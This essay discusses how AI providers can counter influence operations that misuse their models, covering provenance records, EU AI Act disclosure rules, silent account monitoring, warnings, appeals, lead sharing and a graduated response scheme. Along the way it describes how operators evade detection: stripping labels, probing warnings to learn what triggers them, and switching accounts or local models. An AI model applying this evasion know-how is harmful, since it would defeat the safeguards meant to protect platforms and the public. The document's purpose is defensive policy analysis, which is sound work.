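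A provenance record is information attached to a file that describes how it was made, often with a digital signature to reveal tampering. It suits images and video better than comments, since copying and pasting a comment loses the record. Anthropic found that operators removed metadata from their files before delivery, so a missing record proves little.

The provider could instead keep a searchable record of its own outputs. A platform would submit a suspicious comment, and the provider would check whether its model had written it. This works even for short comments if the wording is distinctive, but the provider has to store what its model wrote for every user.

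Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. The rule started to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave systems already on the market extra time, reportedly until 2 December 2026.

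The same article has a separate rule for organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI produced the text, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can usually meet that condition, but an invented journalist at one of LKM Company's sites can't take editorial responsibility, so the company would have had to do so itself or label its articles. Operators who already hide their identity are unlikely to add the label, but honest agencies probably will. A provider can also cite the rule when it asks how a customer plans to publish.

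### Silent monitoring with human review

A provider can leave a suspicious account open and have investigators read its conversations without telling the user. That gives investigators time to find linked accounts and check whether the generated text appears online. If the provider responded visibly, the user would know to change accounts.

Monitoring the account is the option with the most evidence behind it, since most published cases depend on investigators having read users' requests over some period. The evidence comes entirely from successes, though. Providers don't publish how many accounts their staff read and cleared, or how much an operation posted while staff were monitoring it.

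Monitoring would disrupt the debate coach less than a refusal or a mistaken ban, because the coach would notice nothing and could go on preparing for the tournament. But it would invade the coach's privacy more than any of the other options, and the coach can't correct a misunderstanding without knowing about it.

A provider can set a time limit on an investigation. If investigators have found no fake accounts or concealment after, say, two weeks, they close the case and delete their notes. They should act sooner if they see an operator about to send something that could get a real person arrested.

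### Warnings and appeals

Anthropic warns users when it believes that their prompts break its usage policy. For API customers, it ties warnings to thresholds for violations across the whole account. A company that runs a debate-practice app could therefore get a warning because of a few users, which gives it a chance to find them before Anthropic cuts off the app's other users.

Warnings suit people who didn't know the rule or thought nobody would mind. The Kenyan marketer who invented happy customers for local shops might stop if told that fake reviews can lead to a ban. But an operator could use the same message to work out what triggered it. The warning should therefore state the rule without revealing the trigger, for example by saying that the policy forbids fake personas but not mentioning batches of 50 tweets. Anthropic hasn't published how many people stop after a warning, so any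 estimate of how well warnings work is a guess.

Appeals are the only option here that can reverse the damage, though they come after it. Anthropic also lets members of an organisation that it has paused for unusual activity ask for a review, which would help a coach whose school account stopped working because of someone else. According to its help page, replies are taking longer than normal, so a correct decision could arrive after the coach's tournament, when it would be of little use.

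An appeal about political content is fairly easy to investigate. A reviewer can search the internet for some of the comments and, if the user is a debate coach, ask for the tournament's topic. Some people running influence operations will also appeal, and a few will succeed, but investigators will already have read the history of the restored accounts.

The EU's Digital Services Act also affects this option. It requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict an account, and most online platforms to provide a free complaints system whose decisions are not left entirely to software. Anthropic reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude.ai, so these duties may not cover every ban. For those features, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and reports from users.

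### Sharing leads

A provider can tell a platform which accounts posted text from its model, or tell another provider that a banned operator may have moved there. Several investigations began with such tips, including those into Uncle Spam and the Kenyan operator. A tip from Meta also led OpenAI to "No Bell", a likely Russian operation that criticised the United States and its allies in Africa. OpenAI banned No Bell's ChatGPT account and Meta banned its Facebook pages.

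Sharing information about an operation targets its following, which is the hardest part to replace. An operator can switch models in an afternoon, but gaining followers takes longer, although operators can also buy established accounts. One of No Bell's pages, "Kenya Watchtower", was previously called "Farmtown5".

A false lead could spread one company's mistake to several others, and some people send false leads on purpose. The user connected with Chinese law enforcement described provoking a dissident named Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of reports against the replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account but couldn't confirm that the reports were the cause. The user also said a colleague had described forging documents from a US county court to get a platform to remove something.

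A company that receives a lead should investigate before it bans anyone, as Anthropic did in Kenya. The sender can usually limit the lead to public posts and account names, which the recipient can check without seeing anyone's conversations.

### Publishing indicators

Indicators are details that help others recognise an operation, such as web addresses, account names and unusual hashtags. Once published, they can reach small platforms, journalists and researchers who aren't on any company's private list. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says its findings should help industry, governments, civil society and the public identify and disrupt foreign manipulation.

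Some evidence suggests that publicly exposing an operation changes its behaviour. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that the Stop News operation used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta exposed it. But the operation continued, shifting its focus to text and video.

Publication also lets others correct the provider. OpenAI had rated Stop News Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because of its apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to post their material there without permission, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

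Publishing an account name is harder to undo than banning the account. Anthropic listed account names from the S2T case but added that it didn't believe anyone had used them in an operation. Without that note, readers might mistake a real person with a similar username for a fake account. People who run these operations also read such lists, so a provider has to leave out any details it still needs to catch later operations.

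### Privacy and anonymity

Monitoring and identity checks both collect information about people's politics. A provider that required identification before writing about abortion would end up with a list of named people and what they wanted to say. Governments can ask for such records. Anthropic says that it handles these requests in accordance with the law and that they can include the content of conversations. An exile may reasonably fear that the list will leak or that a friendly government will share it with a hostile one.

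The security case also concerns freedom of speech. The same Chinese user described a fake obituary and gravestone pictures for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. The user also said that operators had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, in case the dissidents wanted to move there. OpenAI learned this from the user's prompts, then found matching material online. If OpenAI had not read the prompts, it would have protected the privacy of someone helping to harass people for what they wrote.

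That is a good argument for some monitoring, but a weak one for identity checks. An official with a real name and government backing could easily pass a check, while the exile might not dare to try. A provider can reasonably make identification optional and limit human review to accounts with evidence of concealment. When it clears someone, it could also tell them that a person read their conversations, which would at least let them complain.

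The Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general monitoring duty on the services it covers. Most monitoring of this kind is therefore the provider's own decision, and the provider should be able to defend it to users.

### A graduated scheme for four users

A provider could combine these options and require stronger evidence for each stronger response. Fairly weak evidence can justify a review because a review burdens a legitimate user less than a ban does. The scheme below is the same whether a user asks for one side or both.

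| What the provider sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| Arguments, or invented speakers with no sign of publication | Writes them, with labels on the speakers |
| A large batch of comments by invented people, ready to post | Asks who will publish them and under what names, and applies a volume limit |
| An answer that doesn't fit the account, or steps to make the speakers look real | Has a person review the account without notice |
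| A breach that the user could easily put right | Sends a warning that states the rule |
| Fake accounts in use, or a clear plan to create them | Bans the account, allows an appeal and alerts the platforms |

When a debate coach asks for 100 comments on a tariff, the assistant attributes them to numbered practice speakers, and the coach prints them out. If the coach asks for plain text without labels, the assistant asks why. The coach might answer that students should guess each speaker's job, which is a good reason, and the assistant complies. Nobody reviews the account unless the coach starts asking for things that a classroom doesn't need.

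**The bias researcher** sends 200,000 prompts for and against 50 policies and soon reaches the volume limit. The provider raises the limit after a short application. Applicants need either a university address or a public description of their method, so independent researchers can qualify. The provider doesn't ask to see the hypothesis or the exact prompts in advance, because the researcher may be testing that provider's model. It is reassuring that the prompts come in matched sets and that the answers go to a grader instead of a social media account.

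Suppose an agency wants 300 posts in favour of a port expansion and 300 against it, and won't name its clients. It may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the provider doesn't need the names, but it matters whether readers will see them. The model can write each post with a blank line for the sponsor, which the agency can fill in if it plans to publish the posts under its clients' names. EU rules in force since October 2025 already require political adverts to name their sponsor.

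Suppose the agency instead asks the model to replace the sponsor's line with "a worried local mother". The provider warns the agency that the policy forbids hiding who is behind a message. If the agency then asks for the same posts in the voices of thirty more residents, the provider reviews the account and bans it if the residents don't exist. A provider whose rules forbid campaign work, as OpenAI's do, may have to stop helping earlier.

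**The operator of fake accounts** starts with the same request and explanation as the coach. The model writes the labelled comments, and software removes the labels. Two days later the operator asks for a photograph of the steelworker, a plausible work history and a script that posts from several accounts at random intervals. These requests are enough to prompt a review. An investigator searches for a dozen of the comments and finds nine on X, each posted from a different account.

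The provider bans the operator, looks for linked accounts and sends the nine usernames to X, which can find the other 91 from their shared connections. The operator could have a local model writing new comments by evening, but would have nowhere to post them until they bought or warmed up another hundred accounts.
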